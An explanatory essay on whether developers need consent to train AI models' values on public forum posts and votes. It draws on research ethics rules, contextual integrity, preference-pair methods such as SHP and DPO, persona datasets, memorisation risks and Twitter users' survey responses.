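# Consent for Using Public Online Conversations to Shape AI Models' Values

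## Why agreement is in question when public posts are used to train AI

Developers train AI language models partly on public online conversations, which consist of posts, replies and votes that anyone can read without special permission, although the people who wrote them had a narrower audience in mind. Some of this material teaches a model vocabulary and facts, and some also shapes its values, meaning its stable tendencies to prefer, recommend, condemn or refuse some things over others. Developers and academic researchers collect the conversations in bulk by scraping web pages, using a platform's data interface or licensing the data from the platform, and they seldom ask the writers. The dispute over whether they should ask, and what would count as valid consent, began in research ethics well before chatbots existed.

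### One post, from a forum to a training set

In an invented but ordinary example, a woman writes under a pseudonym to a forum for family advice. Her brother has borrowed a large sum from their mother, who has early dementia, and now insists the money was a gift. She asks whether to tell the rest of the family before a cousin's wedding. She expects answers from the forum's regulars and perhaps a few strangers who have lived through something similar. Sixty people reply. The most upvoted reply urges her to see a lawyer before she speaks to anyone else, while one near the bottom tells her to expose her brother at the reception.

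Two years later, a developer obtains the forum's archive, removes the usernames and sorts the threads. The woman's post can then be used in several kinds of training.

In preference training, a developer trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a less preferred answer. The woman's question can serve as the prompt, and the votes can determine which reply the model learns to favour.

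Persona training teaches a model to speak as a particular person or kind of person. A developer who wants a character who sounds like a blunt, seasoned forum regular could train the model on everything one such regular ever posted, including the answer to this woman.

Safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful or distressed content and respond to it properly. Here the thread is useful as an example of possible financial abuse of an elderly person. The developer might label it that way and attach the response the model should give.

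The obvious worry is exposure, because the post describes a family's money and a mother's illness, and neither the mother nor the brother chose to publish either. But the developer also uses the judgement of the people who replied and voted. They were weighing one woman's dilemma, and after training their verdict influences the advice that a model gives to strangers in other families. Removing usernames reduces the exposure but does not change this use of their judgement, so anonymising the data cannot by itself settle whether the developer needed the speakers' agreement.

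### What would count as agreement

The standard account of why researchers ask permission comes from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979 (available from the US Department of Health and Human Services as *Read the Belmont Report*). The commission cited abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis to watch the disease run its course.

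The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and to protect those who are less able to. Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and here the commission warned against selecting groups "simply because of their easy availability". It was thinking of welfare patients, ethnic minorities and people in institutions. Collecting posts from an open forum is a milder case, but easy availability is a large part of why developers do it.

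Informed consent follows from respect for persons. The Belmont Report divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and says researchers should tell subjects, among other things, that they can withdraw at any time. Data protection law, especially in Europe, adds that consent must be specific, so agreeing to one purpose does not mean agreeing to another. Taken together, these standards require consent to be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable.

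These conditions are hard to meet for the woman on the forum. She would need to be told, in words she can follow, that her thread may teach a model how to advise people about relatives and money. A line about using content "to improve our services" would not be enough. She would need to be free to refuse and still use the forum. Her agreement to preference training would not cover a persona built from her posts. She would also need to be able to withdraw her consent later, which is hard to provide for once a model has learned from her posts.

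The commission also thought that research volunteers may want to know considerably more than patients do, because patients need the treatment, while volunteers take on risk for nothing in return. By that reasoning, a developer owes forum posters, who get nothing from the training, a fuller explanation than a company owes customers who click through the terms of a product they want.

Companies have nonetheless relied most often on users clicking through terms as the form of agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*, people need to understand that accepting a platform's terms is distinct from consenting to research. Its example is Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, published in 2014, which involved nearly 690,000 users. Defenders of the experiment first pointed to Facebook's terms of service, which ran to over 9,000 words and referred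 to research in passing in the data use policy. The policy in force during the experiment later turned out not to have mentioned research.

Fuller consent may be hard to obtain when future uses are unknown. In 2014, Crawford and Schultz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked how anyone could give notice of queries that nobody had thought of yet. Training data raises the same difficulty because a developer may reuse one archive for many models. The Belmont Report offers a partial answer by telling researchers to distinguish cases where disclosure would ruin the study from cases where it would only inconvenience the investigator. Telling people how their existing posts will be used doesn't change those posts, so a developer can't claim that the method requires silence. But contacting millions of pseudonymous accounts, many of them abandoned, would probably be more than an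 inconvenience.

### Why ethics review seldom reaches public posts

In the United States, the main rules for research on people are in the Common Rule, a 1991 federal policy revised in 2017. Universities apply it through institutional review boards, which examine studies before they begin. According to the training provider CITI Program, a board first decides whether the activity is research and whether it involves human subjects.

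Under the rule, a study has a human subject if the investigator intervenes or interacts with a living person, or obtains identifiable, private information about one. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public. A developer who collects the woman's thread never contacts her, and she posted it where anyone could read it. On a plain reading of the rule, she is not a human subject, so a board has nothing to review.

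Federal advisers have supported that reading. In 2013, the advisory committee on human research protections classed an online activity as "public behavior" if any internet user can legally see it without specific permission, but it recommended review where researchers use public information in an identifiable way, as quoted in Florida State University's *study recruitment via social media guidance*. The current rule is more permissive. It exempts research on identifiable information that is publicly available, even if it is sensitive or embarrassing, according to *Differentiating "Public" and "Private" Internet Spaces in IRB Review* (2020) by the review company Advarra.

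Boards do not apply all this uniformly. In a survey reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmer, a scholar of information ethics, and his co-author Chapman asked boards at 77 US institutions about a hypothetical project to scrape readers' comments from newspaper sites in order to predict elections. The researchers would collect usernames, would not inform the commenters and would violate the newspaper's terms. Of the respondents, 28% thought their board would not regard this as human-subjects research, 18% expected an exemption, 21% a quick review and 33% a review by the full board. The scenario combines several complications, so it is hard to tell which of them divided the boards. Even so, whether the commenters got any protection would have depended a good deal on where the researcher worked.

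Research ethics rules mostly do not cover companies. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The Belmont commission defined research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a firm that trains a product on forum threads can say it is doing neither. Firms do not usually put internal studies through formal ethics review unless they are working with a university. After the outcry over the contagion experiment, Facebook created an internal review process, which the scholar Hoffmann criticised in 2016 for revealing little about the ethical values behind the company's products. A developer can therefore use a forum's archive for preference training without anyone outside the firm reviewing the plan.

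### The defence that the data was already public

A moral argument also supports the legal position. Some scholars, particularly in the humanities, treat open web writing as published text. A critic needs no consent to discuss an open blog, and a sociologist needs none to watch people in a park. On this view, the woman published a short text, and a developer who learns from it is doing what any reader may do. The argument has some merit, since she chose an open forum and got her answers because strangers could read her question.

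*But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) is the best-known reply. In September 2008, a team from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released data from the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students, nearly an entire first-year class, at what the team called an "anonymous, northeastern American university". The team had permission from Facebook and the college, and a review board had approved the project, but nobody had asked the students.

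The dataset stayed anonymous for only a few days. Without opening it, Zimmer worked from its codebook, which anyone could download, and the team's public remarks. The size of the class and a reference to New England narrowed the source to seven institutions. The list of degree subjects and a comment about how students choose the friends they will live with pointed to Harvard College. Zimmer did not try to identify individual students. But according to the codebook, Delaware, Montana and Wyoming each had only one student in the data, and the records included political views and sexual interests. The team suspended access within two weeks of the release.

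Jason Kaufman, who led the project, defended it by asking whether someone taking notes on passers-by in a public square must first get their consent. Zimmer called the comparison false. An observer in a square sees only whoever is there, cannot watch everyone and has to guess at age or ethnicity. Kaufman's team had a class list, collected data on a whole cohort year after year, and recorded home states, politics and friendships. The team's research assistants also belonged to the college's own Facebook network, so they could probably see profiles that some students had closed to outsiders. Zimmer also rejected the assumption that no one is wronged until a hacker does damage. In his view, taking personal information out of its intended setting and amassing it for outsiders already violates people's dignity and their control over that information.

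Only part of this critique applies to the family quarrel. The forum was open to everyone, so no insider got around a privacy setting, and a pseudonym gives the woman some protection that the students lacked. The points about scale and purpose do apply, because a harvester takes every thread and uses them for a purpose she had no reason to expect. The point about permission applies too, since the students could complain that nobody had asked them even though the platform, the college and the board had all agreed. The critique did not end the defence that such data is already public. In 2016 a Danish researcher used that defence to justify releasing scraped data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid.

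The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), a scholarly society, has tried since 2002 to give researchers a better guide than the distinction between public and private. Under its guidelines, updated in 2012 and 2019, researchers judge each case by what people in a given venue expect, how sensitive the material is and who might be harmed. The 2019 version, *Internet Research* by Franzke, Bechmann and colleagues (2019), gives more attention to the separate stages of a project and extends the guidance to big data and AI. It is the latest version mentioned in AoIR's *Reminder* (2026), a notice for a discussion in August 2026. A researcher judging the woman's thread this way would consider that it is public and involves no contact with a researcher, but also that its subject is sensitive and one of the people in it is ill. Two careful researchers may reach different answers. The guidelines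 are also written for scholars, and a product team has no duty to read them.

### The same post before and after harvesting

People who post publicly may still have a limited audience in mind. For *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* (2010), Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their tweets and received 226 responses from 181 people. Many named friends, some pictured an ideal reader much like themselves, and some said they wrote only for themselves. The paper notes that users may understand that their potential audience is unlimited, but "we often act as if it were bounded". It examines context collapse, the merging of audiences that a speaker would normally keep apart, as when an employer and an old friend read the same joke. The paper acknowledges that its sample was not representative, and the unexpected readers it discusses are human. Collecting posts for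 AI training extends the problem to a model that takes no part in the conversation and uses it to answer other people.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has developed a more exact tool, contextual integrity. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning a flow that fits the norms of its social setting. Describing a flow requires five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms of transmission. Consent is only one possible term of transmission; information may also be shared in confidence, sold, legally compelled or given on condition that it flows both ways. Nissenbaum responds to the claim that "public is public" by comparing all five values before and after a change. For example, court records were open to anyone who visited the courthouse,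 but putting them online makes them available to different people under different conditions.

The family quarrel can go through the same comparison.

| Parameter | On the forum | In the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman who asks, and those who reply | The platform that licenses the archive, or whoever scrapes it |
| Recipient | Regulars and passing readers | A developer |
| Subject | The woman, her brother and their mother | The same family, and the repliers and voters as sources of judgement |
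| Type of information | A family dispute and advice about it | The same text, with marks for better and worse answers |
| Terms of transmission | Anyone may read and reply; she can edit or delete | Bulk copying under a contract or none; no notice to her; her later deletions need not reach the copy |

In Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's step-by-step version, from *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, such a comparison can end in conformance, breach, or a "lacuna", where no existing norm covers the flow. The thread could count as either of the last two. If the forum's members had a rule against copying posts elsewhere, harvesting the thread breaches it. If the thread dates from 2012, when hardly anyone on a family forum had thought about language models, a lacuna is the more accurate finding. Both findings call for evaluating the interests at stake, wider values such as fairness and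 autonomy, and the purposes of the setting.

That evaluation does not automatically favour the woman. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear disclosure will lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. People who fear that their posts will be harvested may likewise stop writing candidly on forums. But she also allows that the purposes of a setting can override an individual's wishes, as when doctors pass on information to public health officials to contain a disease. A developer could similarly argue that a model that gives sound family advice serves the forum's purpose for far more people. The developer would then have to show that training on popular replies produces sound advice, and explain why nobody could tell the posters that their posts were being used.

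The table has one serious gap, which is that it omits how the recipient will use the posts. Two developers could receive this thread from the same platform on identical terms, one to build a spam filter and the other to teach a model when to side against a relative, and every row would be the same for both. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a further parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The addition matters a great deal for posts that shape a model's values, because the posters would mostly be agreeing to that use.

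## Work out how a post changes what a model values

Datta's suggestion that Nissenbaum add "use" to her parameters helps only if one knows what each kind of training does with a post. Training on a thread can lead a model to reproduce its wording, imitate its author's writing style, or change very slightly which answers it generally favors. A person could reasonably object to one of these effects and not another. Which one occurs depends mostly on the training method, so anyone judging a project should look at the method before asking what people would have agreed to.

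### How votes become preference pairs

Forum votes appeal to developers because voters have already compared the answers for free. But a vote count reflects visibility as well as approval. A reply posted ten minutes after the question collects votes all day, while a better one posted that evening reaches only people still reading.

Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (SHP) holds about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 of Reddit's topic forums, or subreddits, and uses posting times to correct for this. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, adopted the same rule for a larger collection. Where $t$ is the time of a comment and $u$ its votes, comment $i$ beats comment $j$ if

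$$t_i > t_j \quad \text{and} \quad u_i > u_j.$$

The winner has to be the later comment and still have more votes. (One line of SHP's documentation gives the time condition the wrong way round, but its explanation and its data fields both require the winner to be the later comment.)

Suppose the woman with the family quarrel posts her question at 9:00, and four of the sixty replies look like this when a developer collects the thread.

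| Reply | Posted | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Talk to your brother first | 9:10 | 40 |
| B. See a lawyer before you speak to anyone | 11:30 | 212 |
| C. Expose him at the reception | 14:00 | 6 |
| D. Ask your mother's doctor for a written assessment | 16:00 | 70 |

Four replies allow six comparisons, and three of them yield a preference pair: B beats A, D beats A and D beats C. In each case the winner had less time to collect votes, so a head start cannot explain its lead. B and C yield no pair, even though B is 206 votes ahead, because C was posted two and a half hours later and its score may be low only because few people scrolled down to it. The forum almost certainly preferred a lawyer to a public scene, but the dataset does not record that preference. The rule discards many true preferences so that the ones it keeps are more reliable.

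Both datasets have further filters. SHP requires each comment to have a score of at least 2, and leaves out edited posts and comments by deleted users. Kumar and colleagues kept a pair only if the winner had at least twice the loser's votes, which would remove D's win over A. They also took at most five pairs from any thread.

Posting times cannot correct for the influence of Reddit's visible scores, since people tend to upvote what others have upvoted. According to Stanford's documentation, the same users might have ranked the comments differently if they hadn't seen the scores, and the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

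The voters are contributors too, and they are even harder to ask for consent than the writers, because Reddit releases vote totals without saying who voted. A developer could message the author of reply B but can't identify the people whose votes put it at the top.

### What a pair does during training

A common method is to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a number. If it scores two replies $r_i$ and $r_j$, the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap into a probability that people prefer $i$:

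$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model first scores the lawyer reply 1.2 and the talk-first reply 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% probability that the forum prefers the lawyer reply. Training adjusts the reward model to make the forum's actual choice more probable, and if the gap grows to 2, the probability rises to 88%. The developer then has a chatbot answer new questions, scores its answers with the reward model and trains it to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Kumar and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot itself to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one.

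Pooling comparisons can leave minority views out of a chatbot's advice. Suppose that across many threads 70 comparisons out of 100 favour caution and 30 favour confrontation. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A chatbot that always picks the higher-scoring answer will then recommend caution every time, and the 30 dissenting comparisons will have no visible effect on its advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons yields an aggregation rule rather than a neutral human preference. The rule depends on how the developer sampled the pairs, labelled them and set up the training objective.

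Some of those choices look like routine data processing, such as the limit on how many pairs one post can contribute. Changing that limit changes how much each forum counts in the final model, even if every vote stays the same. SHP takes up to 50 comments from a post, which could in principle give 1,225 pairs from one busy thread, while the maximum in Kumar and colleagues' data is five.

### What developers have learned from votes

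Anthropic published an early example of the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues added a stage between ordinary language training and training on purpose-made human comparisons. For this stage they prepared 5.8 million pairs from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the "better" text was a page after editors had reverted suspected vandalism. On Reddit, it was the comment with more upvotes, with no correction for time.

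They limited the Reddit data to 50 subreddits that they thought had the best material. Many were about hobbies or facts, such as gardening, boardgames, askscience and AskHistorians. Others were about how to live: relationship_advice, socialskills, personalfinance, changemyview, philosophy and tifu, where users confess their blunders. Reddit's 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic cites this paper, according to *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025).

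The extra stage helped larger models learn from small sets of purpose-made comparisons, with clear gains at 500 pairs and smaller ones at 5,000. It worked better when the model learned only to tell good samples from bad ones than when it learned the forum's ranking. Askell and colleagues suspected this was because later training often had to undo such rankings. Training on comparisons alone transferred poorly, so they also trained the model to imitate the winning replies word by word.

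Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, have since gone much further in *WorldPM*. They collected votes from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora and trained a model on 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. They then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. When they added the resulting models to Alibaba's internal training process, scores on the company's own evaluations rose by 4% to 8%.

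Much of this may have little to do with values in the moral sense. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3 on RewardBench, almost as high as one trained on the whole network. More data made the models better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers, but did not steadily improve their results on tests of open-ended taste. Early in training, the model agreed with the forum 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer and only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training reduced this bias. Models trained on votes on technical questions seem mainly to learn what a careful answer looks like. Someone who once explained an integral has less reason to object to that than the woman has to object to a verdict on her family.

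Kumar and colleagues chose forums where values differ. Their 1.37 million training pairs come from 187 subreddits, and more than half concern gender and sexuality. They put the subreddit's name before each question so that the model could learn that different communities prefer different answers. Human raters guessed which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. They chose the answer from the model trained with subreddit names 46.5% of the time, against 37.1% for a model trained without them. For r/Conservative, the figures were 50.6% and 27.6%. When the researchers supplied a random subreddit's name instead, an AI judge rated the answers lower.

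These results are suggestive, but only 58% of the raters used the forum they were judging at least occasionally, and knowing the forum improved predictions of real votes by little more than one percentage point at best. Still, other work supports the idea that communities differ in ways a model can detect. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a model to rewrite comments from 13 subreddits to be more or less formal, sarcastic or supportive, and predicted how the votes would change. Even closely related forums differed, with r/askscience favouring very supportive comments far more than its joke offshoot, r/shittyaskscience.

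### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have no useful votes, and asking members of some of them to rate answers could do harm. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) developed a method that needs no labels. It treats a reply as accepted if it survived moderation and drew engagement, such as upvotes on Reddit, retweets on Twitter or a continuing thread on an older forum.

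The method first converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new question, it finds the 150 most similar earlier questions and the replies that the community accepted there. It then measures how crowded the space around each candidate answer is:

$$\log p(x \mid h, c) \propto \log \frac{1}{|B(h)|} \sum_{j \in B(h)} K_\sigma(x, x_j).$$

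Here $x$ is the candidate answer, $h$ is the question, $c$ is the community and $B(h)$ is the set of similar earlier questions. The function $K_\sigma$ is larger the closer the candidate is to an accepted reply $x_j$. An answer near many accepted replies becomes the preferred half of a pair, and one near few becomes the rejected half. DPO then trains the model on these pairs to favor the preferred answers.

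Gerard and Volkova first tested the idea on seven subreddits from the Stanford data, with the votes hidden. Using crowding alone, they identified the reply voters had preferred with accuracy ranging from 57% on a cooking forum to 72% on AskHistorians. Guessing would give 50%, and a model trained on the votes scored 65% to 80%. They then applied the method to two sets of communities where no comparisons existed. The first was eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, with almost 11 million posts in all. The second was Russian-language groups documenting conflict on the social network VK, with over 8 million posts.

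AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the unmodified model's in 72% to 81% of comparisons. The researchers had checked the judges' rankings against experts on 200 examples. The judges preferred the answers in only 54% to 58% of comparisons with a model that had simply learned to imitate the same community's posts. (For the Reddit eating-disorder groups, the paper's text gives 58.8% but its table gives 53.8%.) Most of the improvement therefore came from using the community's writing, and the density method added a little.

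Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent. A post encouraging someone to fast may draw many replies on an eating-disorder forum, and the method would learn from that. It would learn nothing from people who only read, or who left because they disliked the tone. The researchers had ethics approval and worked with clinicians, and they argue that using existing signals avoids the retraumatisation and consent problems of asking people to rate answers. But using old posts also takes away the chance to refuse, which members would have if researchers asked them. Gerard and Volkova say that, without governance and community consent, the method should be used for analysis, not deployment.

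Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *VASTU* that describing a community to a capable model, which might avoid these problems, is a poor substitute for training on its posts. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, each either in the top 5% of its forum by votes or in the lower 70%, and asked models to tell the two groups apart. They mainly measured the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. The best prompted model, GPT-4o with the forum's description and the preceding comment, reached 0.62. A much smaller model trained on the forums' votes reached 0.74. With plain prompting, models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued, often because they marked down jokes, swearing and short answers.

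The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed. A single model trained on all 15 forums scored 0.73, almost as well as 15 separate ones, which suggests that each forum doesn't need its own model. The models learned a good deal from many communities' voting data that they didn't get from prompting, but any one community's data added little to the combined data.

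### Moral verdicts from advice forums

The woman's question resembles the posts on AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. Researchers have repeatedly used the subreddit to teach models moral judgement, and have taken different things from it.

For *Scruples* (2021), Lourie, Le Bras and Choi gathered 32,000 such stories with about 625,000 judgements from the comments, and a model learns to predict the forum's own verdict. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), by Forbes and colleagues, also took situations from the forum, along with a confessions subreddit and other sources, but paid workers wrote its rules of thumb, about 292,000 of them, on what people should and should not do. The forum's repliers therefore can't complain that anyone used their judgement. But the person who described the quarrel still supplied the problem, and strangers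 she never addressed judged it.

The Allen Institute for AI used both datasets to train Delphi, a system it put online in October 2021. Anyone could type in an action and receive a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Its 1.7 million training judgements came from several earlier collections, in which many of the situations were taken from forums and most of the verdicts were given by paid American workers. Members of the public soon got prejudiced answers from it. When Jiang and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, they described Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of US participants, and acknowledged its limited cultural awareness and pervasive bias. That is a more modest claim than many users took from the early demonstration, and it makes the source of Delphi's values clearer.

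Forum verdicts can also enter a model indirectly, through ready-made datasets. Askell and colleagues left AmItheAsshole off their list of subreddits only because it overlapped with Commonsense Morality, a dataset they used at a later stage. A poster who checked only the list of subreddits would have missed this use of the forum. A reviewer should therefore ask where each ready-made dataset came from, as well as which sites the developer collected from directly.

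### Personas built from people's histories

Preference training uses a person's reply once or a few times, but persona training needs much more from each person because it aims to make a model's replies consistent. In 2018, Mazaré and colleagues at Facebook used Reddit to build a dataset of over 5 million personas and some 700 million exchanges. They searched each user's comments for short first-person statements and combined them into a profile. "I look after my mother" might come from a family forum and "I work nights" from a forum for nurses. The model learned to give replies that fitted the profile.

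The method was meant to give a chatbot a stable character, which did not require anyone to recognise the user behind it. But it combines statements that the user made to separate audiences. This is a thorough form of context collapse, since even a devoted reader of one forum would not have seen the whole profile.

Later work has tried to reproduce what particular people write. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested whether simulated users are realistic enough for research on platforms. They gathered political posts by US and German legislators on X from the first half of 2023, along with ordinary users' replies, of which 17.8 million were in English. They kept only the most active accounts. They then trained a small model on this material, gave it examples of a user's earlier exchanges, and compared its replies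 with the user's real ones.

BLEU measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. For English replies, the trained model scored 0.239, while prompting without training scored 0.019. In German, with only 185,000 replies before filtering, the trained model scored 0.021. Imitation therefore depends heavily on the quantity and language of the data, and a prolific English-speaking poster is much more exposed to it than an occasional German-speaking one. Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should not trust such simulations without testing them in the setting where they will use them.

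The model in this experiment learned from training how users reply in general, and the examples in the prompt determined whom it imitated. It did not store a separate character for each person. A persona can thus depend on a file of someone's old posts that the developer keeps separately from the model, and deleting that file may do more for the person than altering the model would. By 2026, the target of imitation could also be a type of person. In Gerard and Volkova's study, judges scored answers partly on authenticity, meaning how closely the answers matched the tone and manner of the community's members.

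### Posts as examples of harm

Safety training uses a post for what it reveals about its writer, and usually takes the right response from another source. For example, researchers at the University of Maryland collected the posts of Reddit users who had written to a forum for suicidal people. Annotators rated each user's risk on a four-step scale from none to severe. A detector trained on this data, which other researchers must apply to access, learns which ways of writing go with a high rating. A developer can then pair the risky messages with replies that clinicians or staff wrote, so that a chatbot learns to respond with care.

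Votes are a poor substitute for such labels. According to Stanford's documentation, SHP is not meant for reducing harm, because it lacks the toxic content a model could learn to detect toxicity from. Wang and colleagues found that starting from StackExchange votes raised a reward model's safety scores in some experiments and lowered them in others. Avoiding harm is also different from meeting a community's standards. Goyal and colleagues found that ranking comments by inoffensiveness alone did slightly worse than chance at identifying the ones that communities valued.

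This use has the strongest public benefit, since a chatbot that fails to notice a suicidal user can do grave damage. It also depends on the most sensitive posts, and it adds to them a stranger's assessment that the person who wrote the post is at severe risk.

### What remains of a post in the model

A model can memorise a post during training and later repeat it more or less word for word. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered over 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and pieces of online chat. Some of the passages came from only one document. If a model memorised the woman's forum post, a stranger's prompt could bring up her account of her mother's illness. She, her mother and her brother all have a privacy interest in preventing this. People whose replies are memorised may also have an interest in controlling copies of their work.

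A reward model produces numbers, so it cannot recite a post, but other stages of preference training can create that risk. Askell and colleagues also trained their models to copy the preferred text, and Kumar and colleagues trained theirs to write the preferred answers before training them on comparisons. A reviewer should ask about every stage in which the model learned to produce the posts, whatever the developer calls the overall project.

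Imitation of a person's style is harder to detect, because the model may write sentences that the person never wrote. A chatbot could give advice in the recognisable voice of the forum's blunt regular, who might think the advice is wrong. Replacing names does not prevent this. People could lose control over their identity and reputation, and those who earn money from their writing could lose income. The results from X suggest that this matters most to prolific posters.

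An aggregate norm is a tendency that many people's posts and votes produce together, such as recommending a lawyer before a confrontation. No single contribution is visible in it. Under Kumar and colleagues' limit, the woman's thread could supply at most five of 1.37 million pairs, and removing them would almost certainly make no measurable difference. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to object to most aggregate norms, though Kumar and colleagues note that a model tied to a named subreddit could reveal its members' beliefs. Contributors have a stronger interest in having a say over who uses the group's judgement. A support forum might gladly help a charity's chatbot but refuse to help an insurer's. That interest belongs largely to the group, including members who were outvoted.

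One model can contain all of these. A developer's showing that a model does not repeat posts addresses the worry about memorised text, but not the objections to imitation or to the use of a community's judgement.

### How far current developers depend on forum data

Developers now have sources of values other than forum votes. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents that set out how their models should behave. In constitutional AI, a model criticises answers using written principles, and its criticisms replace many human judgements. Developers also train on synthetic comparisons, in which one model ranks other models' answers. A company can therefore give a chatbot firm views on family loans without collecting forum votes on the subject.

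The votes are still useful, though. A major developer used 15 million of these pairs in the 2025 Qwen work, and Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor to the original dataset, offers researchers between 1 and 10 million examples from Reddit and StackExchange. The benefit is greatest for developers with little data of their own. When Wang and colleagues trained their largest model on forum votes first, its score on judging computer code improved by 14% if they then used about 7,000 purpose-made comparisons, but by only 1.8% if they used about 800,000. The votes partly replace people the developer would otherwise have to recruit and pay, which weakens any claim that collecting the votes is unavoidable, at least for a rich company.

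A model trained to follow written principles has usually been trained on forum posts already. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and only later teach it which answers to prefer. The later training may override what it learned from a forum. Goyal and colleagues suspect that safety training is one reason models reject casual or edgy comments that communities like. A forum's verdict on one kind of dispute therefore probably has little influence on a general assistant from a large developer. This reasoning doesn't extend to a model built to speak for a particular community, since it is meant to reflect that community's norms.

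Outsiders can seldom check which description fits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models. O'Brien reports that Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for the right to train on its users' public comments, but the training could involve general reading, ranking answers by votes, building personas or all of these. Unless the woman knows which forums a developer used, at which stage and for what purpose, she cannot tell whether to worry about her privacy, her voice or her forum's judgement.

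## Find out what the people who posted expected

If a developer told the woman with the family quarrel which forums it had used and why, she could say whether the use surprised her. Few developers ask anyone this. Researchers have surveyed social media users on related questions for about ten years, and the answers support neither many developers' assumption that people who post in public expect anyone to use their words, nor some critics' assumption that nobody would agree if asked.

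A team that wants to know what people expected has to separate four questions. Did they know that this kind of use happens? Do they think anyone should be allowed to do it without asking? Would they mind if it happened to their own posts? Would they agree if asked? The answers can seem to conflict because many people insist on being asked even though they would readily agree.

### Twitter users and research on their tweets

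*When research is the context* (Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, 2023) builds on a survey of Twitter users that Fiesler and Proferes ran in July 2016 and published in 2018. Fiesler and Proferes recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and reported the answers of 268 who mainly used public accounts. They set aside another 100 whose main accounts were protected, so only approved followers could read them. Those users were consistently less favourable to research.

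Of the 268 respondents, 61.2% had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 42.7% wrongly believed that researchers needed a user's permission to do so. Most of that second group thought research ethics forbade using tweets without permission. When Fiesler and Proferes asked what the rule should be, 64.9% said researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission.

Far fewer people wanted to keep their tweets out of research altogether. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53.4% would agree, 13.8% would refuse and the rest said it would depend. Given the choice, 29.1% would opt out of all academic research and 46.3% would not. So at least half the sample objected to use without permission but would not flatly refuse a request. A developer therefore can't assume that people who want to be asked would refuse, and can't treat their likely agreement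 as a reason not to ask, since many of them evidently cared about being asked.

Fiesler and Proferes then added details one at a time. In the table, "uncomfortable" and "comfortable" each combine the "somewhat" and "very" answers, and the remaining respondents were neutral.

| How would you feel if researchers... | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| used one of your tweets (no further detail) | 27% | 49% |
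| never told you | 67% | 17% |
| told you afterwards | 50% | 29% |
| analysed it along with millions of others | 21% | 53% |
| analysed it along with a few dozen others | 47% | 29% |
| used a public tweet that you had later deleted | 64% | 16% |
| quoted it with your username | 56% | 22% |
| quoted it anonymously | 26% | 48% |
| used your entire Twitter history | 49% | 33% |

Building preference pairs from a whole forum resembles the table's row on analyzing millions of tweets, which bothered few people. About half were bothered by the use of a person's entire history, which is closer to building a persona from everything one regular ever wrote. But real projects combine several of these features. A developer who collects a forum's posts usually takes millions of them and tells nobody, and the table cannot show whether the scale would reassure people more than the lack of notice would bother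 them.

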